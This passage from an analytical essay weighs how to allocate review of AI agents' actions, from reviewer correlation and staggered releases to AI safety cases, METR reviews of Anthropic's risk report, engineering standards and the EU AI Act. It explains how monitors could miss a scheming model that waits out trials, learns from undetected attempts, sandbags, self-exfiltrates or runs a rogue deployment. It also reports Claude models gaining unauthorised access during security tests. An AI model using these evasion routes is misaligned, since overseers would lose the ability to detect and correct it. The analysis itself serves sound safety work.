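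These savings assume that the company stops the whole group when it finds one bad action. They also assume that a reviewer who misses the fault in one batch has the same 80% chance of catching it in the next. The second assumption is reasonable if reviewers miss faults through momentary lapses, but if they don't understand the fault, they may approve every batch. Customers also may not wait for a batch to fill, so the company might have to check replies as they go out and accept a somewhat larger loss.

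Groups can overlap. If one model does all four types of work, a single fault could affect all four, so the company also needs a limit on the model as a whole. Based on METR's findings, it may also need to limit how many agents can reach one another, because many small groups become one large group if the isolation between them fails.

### Staggering releases

When a new model version comes out, the company with 1,000 copies could switch ten of them first. If the new version has a fault that makes every copy fail, the ten failures would do 100 units of harm (10²), compared with a million (1,000²) if all 1,000 had switched.

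Staggering works better the sooner a fault shows up. A 30-day trial has a 96% chance of revealing a fault that appears on one day in ten, but only a 3% chance of revealing one that appears on one day in 1,000. Staggering therefore protects against common faults in a new release, but does little about rare ones and nothing about a scheming model that waits until the trial ends.

The company could also keep several different models running permanently. If it divided the 1,000 copies among ten models that failed independently, expected harm would fall from 1,000 units a day to about 101. Real models share errors, so the benefit would be smaller. Ten models would also take more work to test, and each would have a shorter record from which to estimate its error rate.

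### Choosing a different kind of reviewer

Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, which reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without a detectable loss of accuracy. At that correlation, the ten copies were equivalent to about two independent ones. Mixing two model families reduced the correlation to about 0.40.

Mixing strong and weak models can add more independence. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models with downloadable weights. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the added independence didn't always improve decisions. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5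 and Grok 4.5 alone. On another, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%.

A weak judge can be more useful for raising an alarm than for voting. If a leading judge is wrong 8% of the time, the figures above imply that a second leading judge would disagree with about 40% of its errors. A small judge that is wrong 34% of the time would disagree with about 55% of them, because it makes different mistakes. But it would also object to about a third of the correct decisions. With 1,400 actions a day, that would mean more than 400 false alarms for human reviewers who have time for 100 checks. The small judge is worth using only on a short list of high-harm actions, where people have time to investigate each disagreement.

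Human reviewers may be the best source of less correlated errors. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent reviewers, about twice the figure for the nine AI judges. This advantage could shrink if people come to rely on the models they review. Spiro looked for such an effect in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. People's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but no more than their shared movement towards the truth would explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its forecasters were unusually skilled, so it doesn't rule out such an influence.

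People may also have shared some of the models' biases before they started using them. Human errors from before ChatGPT were already distributed across five subject areas much like the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87, though five areas are too few to be sure. Models learn from human writing, so a human reviewer isn't automatically independent of them. The company can at least avoid making the problem worse by having reviewers decide what a change should do before they read the agent's explanation of it.

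## Which rule do AI safety cases rely on?

A safety case for an advanced AI model has to show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so, like the consequence rule, it starts with how much harm the model could do. The arguments developers have published so far depend largely on models being too weak to do that harm unnoticed, so they justify light supervision only until the models improve.

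### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as an argument that the chance of a catastrophe during a set period is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%. They recommend lower levels for worse catastrophes, so severity determines how small a probability the developer has to demonstrate. They sort the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

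A developer making an *inability argument* claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A red team first lists ways to cause one, then designs simpler tasks that a model would need to manage to carry out those plans. The developer trains the model on these tasks, for instance with human demonstrations. If the model still fails, it presumably can't carry out the plans either. The training partly addresses sandbagging, because a model that was only pretending to be incapable should improve.

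If an inability argument succeeds, the developer can review the model's actions lightly, since even the worst of them would not be catastrophic. The argument concerns only *L*, the worst plausible harm, not *p*, the chance of error. A model that gets 15% of invoices wrong can still be too weak to cause a catastrophe. But the argument fails once the model is capable enough to cause one, which is just when the error-rate rule would relax supervision. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which applies safety cases to models that might manipulate people, predicts that future systems will become too capable for inability arguments to hold.

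A *control argument* is the claim that the safeguards around a model prevent it from causing a catastrophe. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, this covers a database agent whose permission settings stop it from deleting records. Control arguments are based on the assumption that some models and users will pursue the most harmful strategy they can. This amounts to setting *p* to 1, the same pessimistic assumption that led to the consequence rule.

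At the first company, a red team playing a hostile agent would defeat the error-rate rule through the unreviewed live database. Under the consequence rule, with perfect reviewers, it could do at most $830,000 of harm a day, as calculated earlier. If the company can survive that loss, it has the start of a control argument, but it would still have to measure its reviewers' real catch rate and show that its red team is at least as resourceful as the agent. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* argues that this claim about the red team becomes hard to justify once a model's abilities are comparable to those of human experts.

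A *trustworthiness argument* is that the model could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. This is the closest of the four to the error-rate rule, since good behaviour in tests becomes a reason to supervise less. However, a good record alone can't establish a probability as low as Clymer and colleagues have in mind. By the 3/*n* formula, showing that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without one.

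Developers therefore need some other reason to expect good behaviour to continue. They could argue that the model isn't waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, or that it internally represents whether its actions are safe and believes they are. Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that either argument would probably require fundamental research advances.

In a *deference argument*, AI advisers judge that other AI systems are safe, and the developer shows that these advisers are at least as reliable as human experts. People would then check the advisers instead of individual actions. The advisers might make the same mistakes as the systems they judge, or have a stake in the answer, as some of the Claude judges in Lynch and colleagues' experiment apparently did.

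Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness and finally deference as models become more powerful. A developer's safety case can combine several of these arguments, as Anthropic's latest risk report does.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models as of 15 July 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. One section is about the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation deliberately tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely.

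Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen. A model could undermine safety research by quietly holding back effort or by targeted sabotage. It could help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or poisoning training data. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running secretly inside the company. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

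The section excludes honest mistakes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers this scope too narrow, because the failures at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face attack did much of their harm incidentally. A company can't use this kind of safety case to find out how often its agent will enter an invoice incorrectly.

Anthropic divides misalignment by whether it already has reason to believe that it exists, and by how widely it occurs. *Pervasive* misalignment affects behaviour across many kinds of input, so it should show up in training or testing. *Context-dependent* misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. For each type, the risk is the product of three factors:

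probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The first two factors correspond roughly to *p* and *L*, and the third to the reviewers' miss rate. Anthropic doesn't put numbers on them, but it argues for the following ratings.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
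| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

For known misalignment, Anthropic concedes that the probability is high and relies on the other two factors. Under an error-rate rule, reviewers would focus on this misbehaviour because it is common. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic relies mostly on the low probability.

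Mowshowitz doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than pervasive misalignment. A model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and that may be the case for most of its deployment. A patient schemer would count as misaligned in this context-dependent way.

### The claim that supports the others

The most important claim in the section is that models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to oversee them. Anthropic cites as evidence tests in which models were bad at reasoning without leaving traces, keeping relevant thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave.

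This is an inability argument about deception. It shows that a model would probably leave evidence if it tried to do harm, not that it couldn't do harm. Anthropic then uses the absence of such evidence to argue that severe misalignment is unlikely.

Clean logs are strong evidence that a model is aligned only if a misaligned model would probably have left signs in them. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, and that an aligned model would leave no signs of misalignment. If a misaligned model would leave signs 95% of the time, finding none lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If it would leave signs 10% of the time, finding none lowers it to about 9%.

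Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The estimates of the probability of misalignment and the strength of the safeguards both depend on it, so a developer shouldn't count them as two independent protections. The report also lists ways the claim could be wrong. Covert capabilities might be stronger than they appear or change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

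This argument, like other inability arguments, needs renewing as models improve. Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now but will become less true, and notes that all the evidence comes from evaluations.

### If a model keeps trying

Anthropic also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned. For use inside the company, it treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, with a further argument for models that quietly hold back effort. The main argument about reversible threats has four steps:

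1. A model that tries to cause serious harm will probably have to try several times.
2. Many of those attempts will happen where Anthropic monitors activity.
3. Monitoring will probably detect at least one of them.
4. After detecting one, people will probably stop the harm.

Some invented numbers show why the first step matters. Suppose monitoring covers 80% of attempts and detects half of those it covers. Each attempt then has a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of detection. If attempts are independent, the chance of detecting at least one in *n* is

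1 − (1 − 0.4)^*n*

A monitor with a 40% chance of detecting a single attempt has about a 92% chance of detecting at least one of five. A developer can therefore detect persistent misbehaviour with quite a weak monitor. Similarly, if the company whose reviewers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands had them review every command, they would have about a 77% chance of catching at least one of ten dangerous commands.

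But detecting one attempt doesn't undo the earlier ones. On the first set of figures, a model that kept trying would make an average of 1.5 undetected attempts before the developer caught one. That may be acceptable if each attempt adds a code flaw that engineers can later remove. If the first attempt copies the model to an outside computer, the developer has a 60% chance of missing it, and even detecting it an hour later may not help.

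This is why irreversible threats need a separate argument. Anthropic focuses on two, a model copying itself outside the company and a rogue deployment persisting inside it, and argues that it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from either. Mowshowitz is unconvinced, particularly by the idea that Anthropic could limit the damage after a model had escaped.

An appendix to the report distinguishes monitoring after the event from measures that can block an action, such as security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), isolated environments and reviews of code changes. Irreversible threats require blocking measures, just as irreversible actions require review beforehand, so on this point the safety case follows the consequence rule's reasoning.

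### Where the calculation breaks down

The 92% figure also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of detection and that one miss doesn't make another more likely. Two changes to the example show how much the figure depends on these assumptions. In the first, the model learns from each undetected attempt and halves the chance of detection next time. In the second, there is a 50% chance that the monitor can't recognise this kind of sabotage and catches none of it. Otherwise, it catches every attempt it covers.

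| Attempts | Independent | Model learns | Monitor recognises all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 92% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 61% | 50% |

A developer that measured only the chance of detecting a single attempt would get 40% in every column. To find out which column applies, it would have to run repeated attempts by the same method and see whether the monitor misses them together.

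Copies of a model can pass on what they learn even if each starts with no memory of earlier attempts, as the agents that shared a message board before the Hugging Face attack did. A model that knows which 20% of activity goes unmonitored could also make all its attempts there.

Anthropic's searches show how misses can be correlated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, so it would have missed every incident in that set. Anthropic discovered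 the omission in August and found the fourth incident, which dated from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe or worse. This wider search suggests such incidents were rare, but Anthropic took about seven months to find one of them. That delay may be tolerable for damage people can repair, but it would be far too long for an escaped model.

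The fourth step can fail too. If people respond correctly to 90% of detections, the 92% falls to 83%. Mowshowitz suspects that a dangerous attempt might not stand out from the misbehaviour Anthropic already detects and tolerates. A monitor could then flag the attempt without anyone realising it needed a different response.

### METR's reviews

In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or on Anthropic's efforts to train models to behave well.

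In Clymer and colleagues' terms, METR found the argument from inability more persuasive than those from control or trustworthiness. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR could thus agree with Anthropic's rating while rejecting much of the case for it. This matters for stronger models, because safeguards might still work on them, but the argument from inability fails once a model gains the capabilities its predecessor lacked. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.1, which matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on the company's internal cybersecurity tests.

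METR also read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. A reader of the public report would therefore probably have too much confidence in the detection step. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the publication process.

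METR has judged conclusions and arguments separately elsewhere. In May, METR (2026) found that another section of Anthropic's February report, on models automating AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August version of that section and draws on far more non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

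### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic made a similar argument about two weaker models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low, but not fully negligible. Its evidence for low risk was stronger for harm that would take a long covert effort than for harm from one-off actions, so the difficulty with single irreversible attempts isn't new.

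METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the pilot report that the risk was low. The pilot report's conclusion also covered future models, but only within a specified scope. A limit like this is useful in any safety case that relies on a model's inability to cause harm, because people then know when they have to make the argument again.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic kept its risk rating at "very low" in February 2026 and raised it to "low" in August. Anthropic attributes the rating to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, in a later document on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Its individual claims in August still pointed to a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating in case the reasoning was wrong. This is sensible when so many claims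 depend on one uncertain claim about covert capabilities.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. It considers whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so.

The three questions correspond closely to the first three kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that a model lacks the means (inability), the motive (trustworthiness) or the opportunity (control). The developer needs only one of these arguments, but it must be convincing.

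METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for a minimal rogue deployment, though they couldn't have made one highly robust. This is consistent with Anthropic's "very low" rating from the same period, because a small deployment that people can shut down is far from a catastrophe. But the remaining protection was again a limit on what the agents could do. METR also left out indirect ways of undermining human control, such as sabotaging safety research, which Anthropic's report covers.

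### Are safety cases worth making?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is too early to ask outsiders to verify safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests only because it learned to game them in training.

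Cotra would rather have investigators form their own hypotheses about the risk, look for evidence in many ways, and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy safety practices that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster AI development could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge whether the investigators had done a good job. METR's October review supports Cotra's point, since outsiders couldn't see the examples that made METR doubt Anthropic's monitoring.

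Clymer and colleagues give the main argument for safety cases. They were responding to proposals that asked developers for evidence of safety without explaining what would count, including a California bill that required a "positive safety determination". In a safety case, developers must state which outcomes they are ruling out and what they are assuming. To guard against one-sided arguments, Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators also review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Auditors would keep checking the safety case after deployment and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it.

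The reaction to Anthropic's report partly supports this defence. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of such reports but came to value this one, partly because it disclosed alarming information that Anthropic could have kept private. Because the claims were numbered, Mowshowitz could also identify which ones were unpersuasive, such as the one about models copying themselves out. Cotra objects mostly to the evidence behind such claims, and a developer could answer much of that objection by publishing the tests and examples that support each one. For the monitoring claims in the August report, Anthropic would have to release the examples it withheld.

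## How do standards, laws and AI companies combine the two?

Engineers had standards for how much scrutiny software needs long before AI safety cases existed. Those standards all start from how bad a failure would be, but they combine that with different factors. Laws and guidance on AI also start from consequences, and some guidance allows less oversight after a good record.

### Safety engineering

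DO-178C is the main standard for software on aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way to comply with its rules. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), engineers assign software a minimum level based on how severe a failure would be, and should then meet every objective for that level. *DO-178C Guidance*, by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, lists 71 objectives for software whose failure would be "catastrophic", 69 for "hazardous", 62 for "major", 26 for "minor" and none if failure wouldn't affect safety.

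This applies the consequence rule to engineering effort. Engineers don't reduce the effort even when they expect the software to be reliable, and they could hardly test that expectation, since nobody can run a program for billions of hours before using it. They do this work before the aircraft flies, but a company with AI agents also has to decide what to check while the agents are working, because the agents keep meeting situations that nobody tested.

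The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, uses an ordinary risk matrix for most hazards. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. The stated reason is that the chance of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot come from historical data. Engineers look up the two factors in a table, where 1 requires the most analysis and testing and 5 requires none:

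| Control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, and nothing can reliably intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Acts alone, but independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Needs someone or something else to complete the command, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Only informs a decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has no safety role | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

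At the second company, a $5 million infrastructure error would count as critical, so an agent that changed infrastructure on its own would get a 1. If an engineer had to complete each change and the company added redundant safeguards, the agent would get a 3. Losses below $100,000 are negligible on this scale, so the company would test database changes no more thoroughly than emails, even though the expected loss from database changes is 50 times higher.

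The argument for leaving out probability is weaker for an agent that sends 1,000 emails a day, because the company can soon estimate the agent's error rate. The argument still holds for infrastructure changes.

Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers who skip the analysis required for software rated 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as high. A manager must then either pay for the analysis or seek formal acceptance of the risk. A company could likewise treat any untested agent as high-risk by default.

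IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in machinery and industrial plants, comes closer to expected loss. The IEC (2004), which publishes the standard, illustrates it with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover must stop the blade within a second. How reliable this mechanism must be depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on how often people lift the cover. The standard has four levels of required reliability, and this mechanism needs the second lowest.

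Engineers can then work out how much protection each safeguard has to provide. Suppose the second company wants to cut the expected loss from a database change fiftyfold, from $250 to $5, the same as for an email. Reviewers who catch 80% of bad changes cut the loss fivefold, so the company needs another safeguard, such as automatic backups, that independently cuts it tenfold.

In its guidance on control systems, HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, limits how reliable such calculations can assume people to be. It typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it allows one in 100 at best. These operators respond to an alarm, ideally with a simple written procedure. Someone reading an agent's proposed change has to notice the problem first, so one in ten is probably optimistic.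 For safety-related alarms, HSE also cites industry guidance that companies should state and verify the workload and performance they claim for operators, which few companies could do for the people who approve their agents' actions.

Under IEC 61508, a whole system that does several jobs must meet the strictest requirement for any of them, unless the jobs are sufficiently independent. By that reasoning, if one agent answers customers and changes the live database with the same credentials, the company should secure all of the agent's work to the level the database needs. But the standard doesn't cover precautions against people deliberately damaging a system, so a company can't rely on these calculations if its model might be scheming.

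### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sorts systems into risk classes by intended use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system counts as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU safety laws, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure as examples. A low error rate doesn't move a system into a lower class.

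Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can interrupt them and override or reverse their output. It mostly covers what overseers must be able to do, and does not specify how many decisions they should check. A lender could comply with an interface that lets staff reverse any credit decision, and still have to work out which decisions staff should check.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. These standards may give more detail on how much checking is enough.

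Classifying systems by intended use works badly for AI agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An online shop's agent could have permission to delete every customer record and still fall outside the listed high-risk areas. The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar mistake when it treated its security tests as low-risk because of their purpose, even though the agents had access to the whole internet. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is doubtful when an agent can adapt its plans and use new tools.

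### Guidance for agents

The guidance written specifically for agents focuses on individual actions. The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), ties human decisions to risk and reversibility and lets companies relax approvals for agents that have performed well. It draws partly on a Singapore government framework that names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that users set themselves. The first two belong to the consequence rule. Unusual behaviour is closer to a sign of error, though it could also indicate sabotage.

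OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a person's behalf, had three levels of control, all based on what an action could do. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

Bengio and colleagues also report that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to wear reviewers down or give them harmless-looking summaries. A company that asks reviewers to approve too many actions could therefore make an attack easier.

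Relaxing approval requirements as agents build a good track record would reduce the number of prompts. But the companion report doesn't specify how long that record has to be, or whether success at one kind of work should count towards another.

### Thresholds for whole models

AI companies' safety frameworks set safeguards for each model. The companies define *capability thresholds*, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do, and commit to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model can do them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. "Capability" here means the power to do harm, so a more capable model needs stronger safeguards.

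A *risk threshold* instead states how much risk is too much, such as a 0.1% chance per year of a particular disaster. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people ultimately care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and make decisions mainly using the capability thresholds. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates improved, and think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds.

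Suppose a company accepts a 0.1% chance per year that its agent destroys the customer database. It estimates that an agent able to get around its permissions would have a 2% chance per year of trying to do so. Safeguards must then stop at least 95% of attempts, because 2% × 5% = 0.1%. The company can turn this into a capability threshold. If a model can get around its permissions in a test, the company may deploy it only with safeguards that stop at least 95% of attempts.

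Engineers can run that test, which is easier than estimating the yearly risk for each new model. But the threshold still depends on the 2% estimate. If the true figure is 10%, safeguards that stop 95% of attempts leave a risk of 0.5%, five times what the company meant to accept. The test can also fail if the model underperforms on purpose. The company also needs an allocation rule, because the threshold doesn't determine which of the day's 1,400 actions people should read.

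### Letting the agent ask

The agent itself could decide when it needs a person. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between an agent and a human. At each step, an existing AI model proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to go ahead ("play") or defer ("ask"), and at the same time the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down. In every other case the proposed action goes ahead, so the human cannot stop an agent that chooses to play.

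The main theorem gives conditions under which this is safe. Each player's long-run payoff, or value, must consist of a shared part and a private part that the player's own choices cannot affect. For the human, this is

*V* = *Φ* + *U*

where *Φ* is the shared part and *U* depends only on what the agent does. If the agent gains by playing instead of asking, *Φ* must have risen, because the agent's own private part cannot change. Overman and Bayati also assume that the human's *U* does not fall when the agent asks less, which rules out cases where the human benefits from being asked for its own sake. Under these two assumptions, the human cannot lose when the agent gains by acting alone.

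The simplest way to satisfy them is to give both players the same payoff, with a penalty for unsafe actions and small costs for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then almost true by definition, since anything good for the agent is equally good for the human. In a single step where oversight always prevents the harm, asking is worthwhile when the chance of harm times the penalty exceeds the combined cost of asking and overseeing. This is the condition *p* × *L* × *d* > *c* with a perfect reviewer, so a well-trained agent would allocate oversight by expected loss.

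Overman and Bayati tested the idea on 144 simulated office and household tasks with unclear instructions, such as a request to place a first cryptocurrency trade without saying what to buy or how much. They trained an agent on 114 tasks and tested it on the other 30. The agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. A language model played the human, so the test did not include human fatigue. The researchers also specified which situations were risky and penalised the mistakes during training. A real company would have to supply that information itself, and it often can't for rare errors.

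The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent's goals differ from the human's. If each player's payoff can differ from a common payoff by up to *κ* at each step, the human can lose up to 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*) when the agent gains by playing. Here *γ* measures how much the players value the future. With *γ* = 0.99 and *κ* = 0.2, the human can lose up to 80. By comparison, the penalty for a safety violation in another experiment was only 50.

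A scheming agent would never ask about actions it wanted to hide. Overman and Bayati acknowledge assuming a cooperative agent, and present the game as a complement to controls designed for hostile ones. A company can still benefit from an agent's questions if the agent can add reviews but never remove them. The company should also limit the reviewer time these questions take, or an agent could hide a dangerous change among trivial requests.

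### Testing a combined rule

The second company, whose best use of 100 reviews was to check database changes, could combine the rules. For example, it could use 40 reviews for infrastructure changes because they could do the most harm, 50 for database changes because they have the highest expected loss, and ten for emails and code edits picked at random. If reviewers catch 80% of bad actions, the three groups of reviews would prevent $1,600, $10,000 and about $60 of loss a day, respectively.

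| Reviews of infrastructure / database / random others | Loss prevented if estimates are right | Loss prevented if infrastructure errors are ten times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 / 0 (expected loss) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 100 / 0 / 0 (consequence rule) | $4,000 | $40,000 |
| 40 / 50 / 10 (combined) | About $11,700 | About $26,100 |
| 56 / 44 / 0 | About $11,000 | $31,200 |

If the estimates are right, the combined rule costs the company about $8,300 a day more than reviewing only database changes, with about $6,400 of that going to infrastructure reviews and $1,900 to random ones. If infrastructure errors are ten times as likely as the company thinks, the combined rule instead saves it about $6,100 a day. The break-even point is about 6.2 times as likely.

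This protection adds a lot to the average loss, so a company that cares only about that average should never split its reviews. It should spend them all on database changes if it thinks the chance of the tenfold error is below 44%, and all on infrastructure if it thinks the chance is higher.

A split makes sense for a company that wants to avoid being badly wrong. If infrastructure errors are ten times likelier than first estimated, the expected-loss choice prevents $20,000 a day less than the best choice. If the original estimate is right, the consequence rule falls short by $16,000. The combined rule falls short by at most about $13,900. By this standard, 56/44 is better than 40/50/10, since it falls short by only about $9,000 in either case. But it has no random reviews, so nobody would check emails or code edits.

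The random reviews save little by stopping errors directly, so their value is mainly in what the company learns from them. In a month, reviewers would read about 250 emails and find roughly ten bad ones, which is enough to notice if the error rate had doubled. The company learns much less from the infrastructure reviews. Even if errors were ten times likelier than estimated, 40 reviews a day would catch one only about every 310 days. The main reason to do these reviews is therefore to limit large losses. If a $5 million loss would bankrupt the company, it should set *L* above $5 million. Once *L* is more than five times the dollar loss, ranking by expected loss puts infrastructure first anyway.

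### When should a good record reduce review?

Aviation regulators give past performance a limited role. When a manufacturer reuses old software, the FAA expects it to examine the software's service history and plan fixes for any safety problems. But a clean history doesn't lower the level the software has to meet. Manufacturers may keep using an older development process for new software only if that process has already produced certified software at the same level or higher. Under similar rules for AI agents, sending 10,000 good emails wouldn't give an agent more freedom to change a database.

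An AI system's record in one setting may not carry over to another, even when the work is the same. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. Claude lost money at first, then did much better in Anthropic's offices with improved models and oversight tools. When the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, users found new ways to manipulate it, and it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

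The record also has to be longer when errors could do more harm. If a review costs $30, the company can stop reviewing database changes once their error rate is below 0.075%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 5,000 changes in which reviewers find no errors, allowing for the 20% of errors they miss. At 50 reviews a day, that is 100 days. For infrastructure changes the cut-off is 0.00075%, and at 40 reviews a day the company would need about 34 years. The company can reasonably reduce review of database changes based on an agent's record, but it will have replaced its model many times before any agent could build a long enough record on infrastructure changes.

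Even for database changes, the company shouldn't reduce review to zero, because a model that planned to sabotage its work later would have the same clean record. Suppose the company reviews a random ten of the day's 100 changes instead of 50, and stops the agent when it first catches a bad one. A model that then began to sabotage every change would do about $575,000 of harm on average before the company caught it, compared with $75,000 at 50 reviews a day. A company that couldn't absorb the larger loss should keep more reviews. It should also return to full review when the model, its permissions or the type of work changes.

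### When limits work better than review

Other safeguards often protect against severe harm better than review does. MIL-STD-882E lists safety measures in order of decreasing effectiveness. Engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then redesign the system to reduce it, then add protective devices, then warnings. Procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. Asking a person to read each proposed change is one such procedure. The IEC guide also puts inherently safe design first, and the machine it describes protects the operator's hand without anyone watching the blade.

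The equivalent for an AI agent is to limit what it can reach. Suppose the second company restricts its agent to one small group of servers at a time, which reduces the cost of the worst infrastructure error from $5 million to $500,000. The expected loss per change falls from $50 to $5, saving $4,500 a day across 100 changes. Doing 100 reviews of those changes would have saved less, and the limit leaves reviewers free to check database changes. The limit also works on every change, including those made by a scheming agent that detects that it isn't being monitored.

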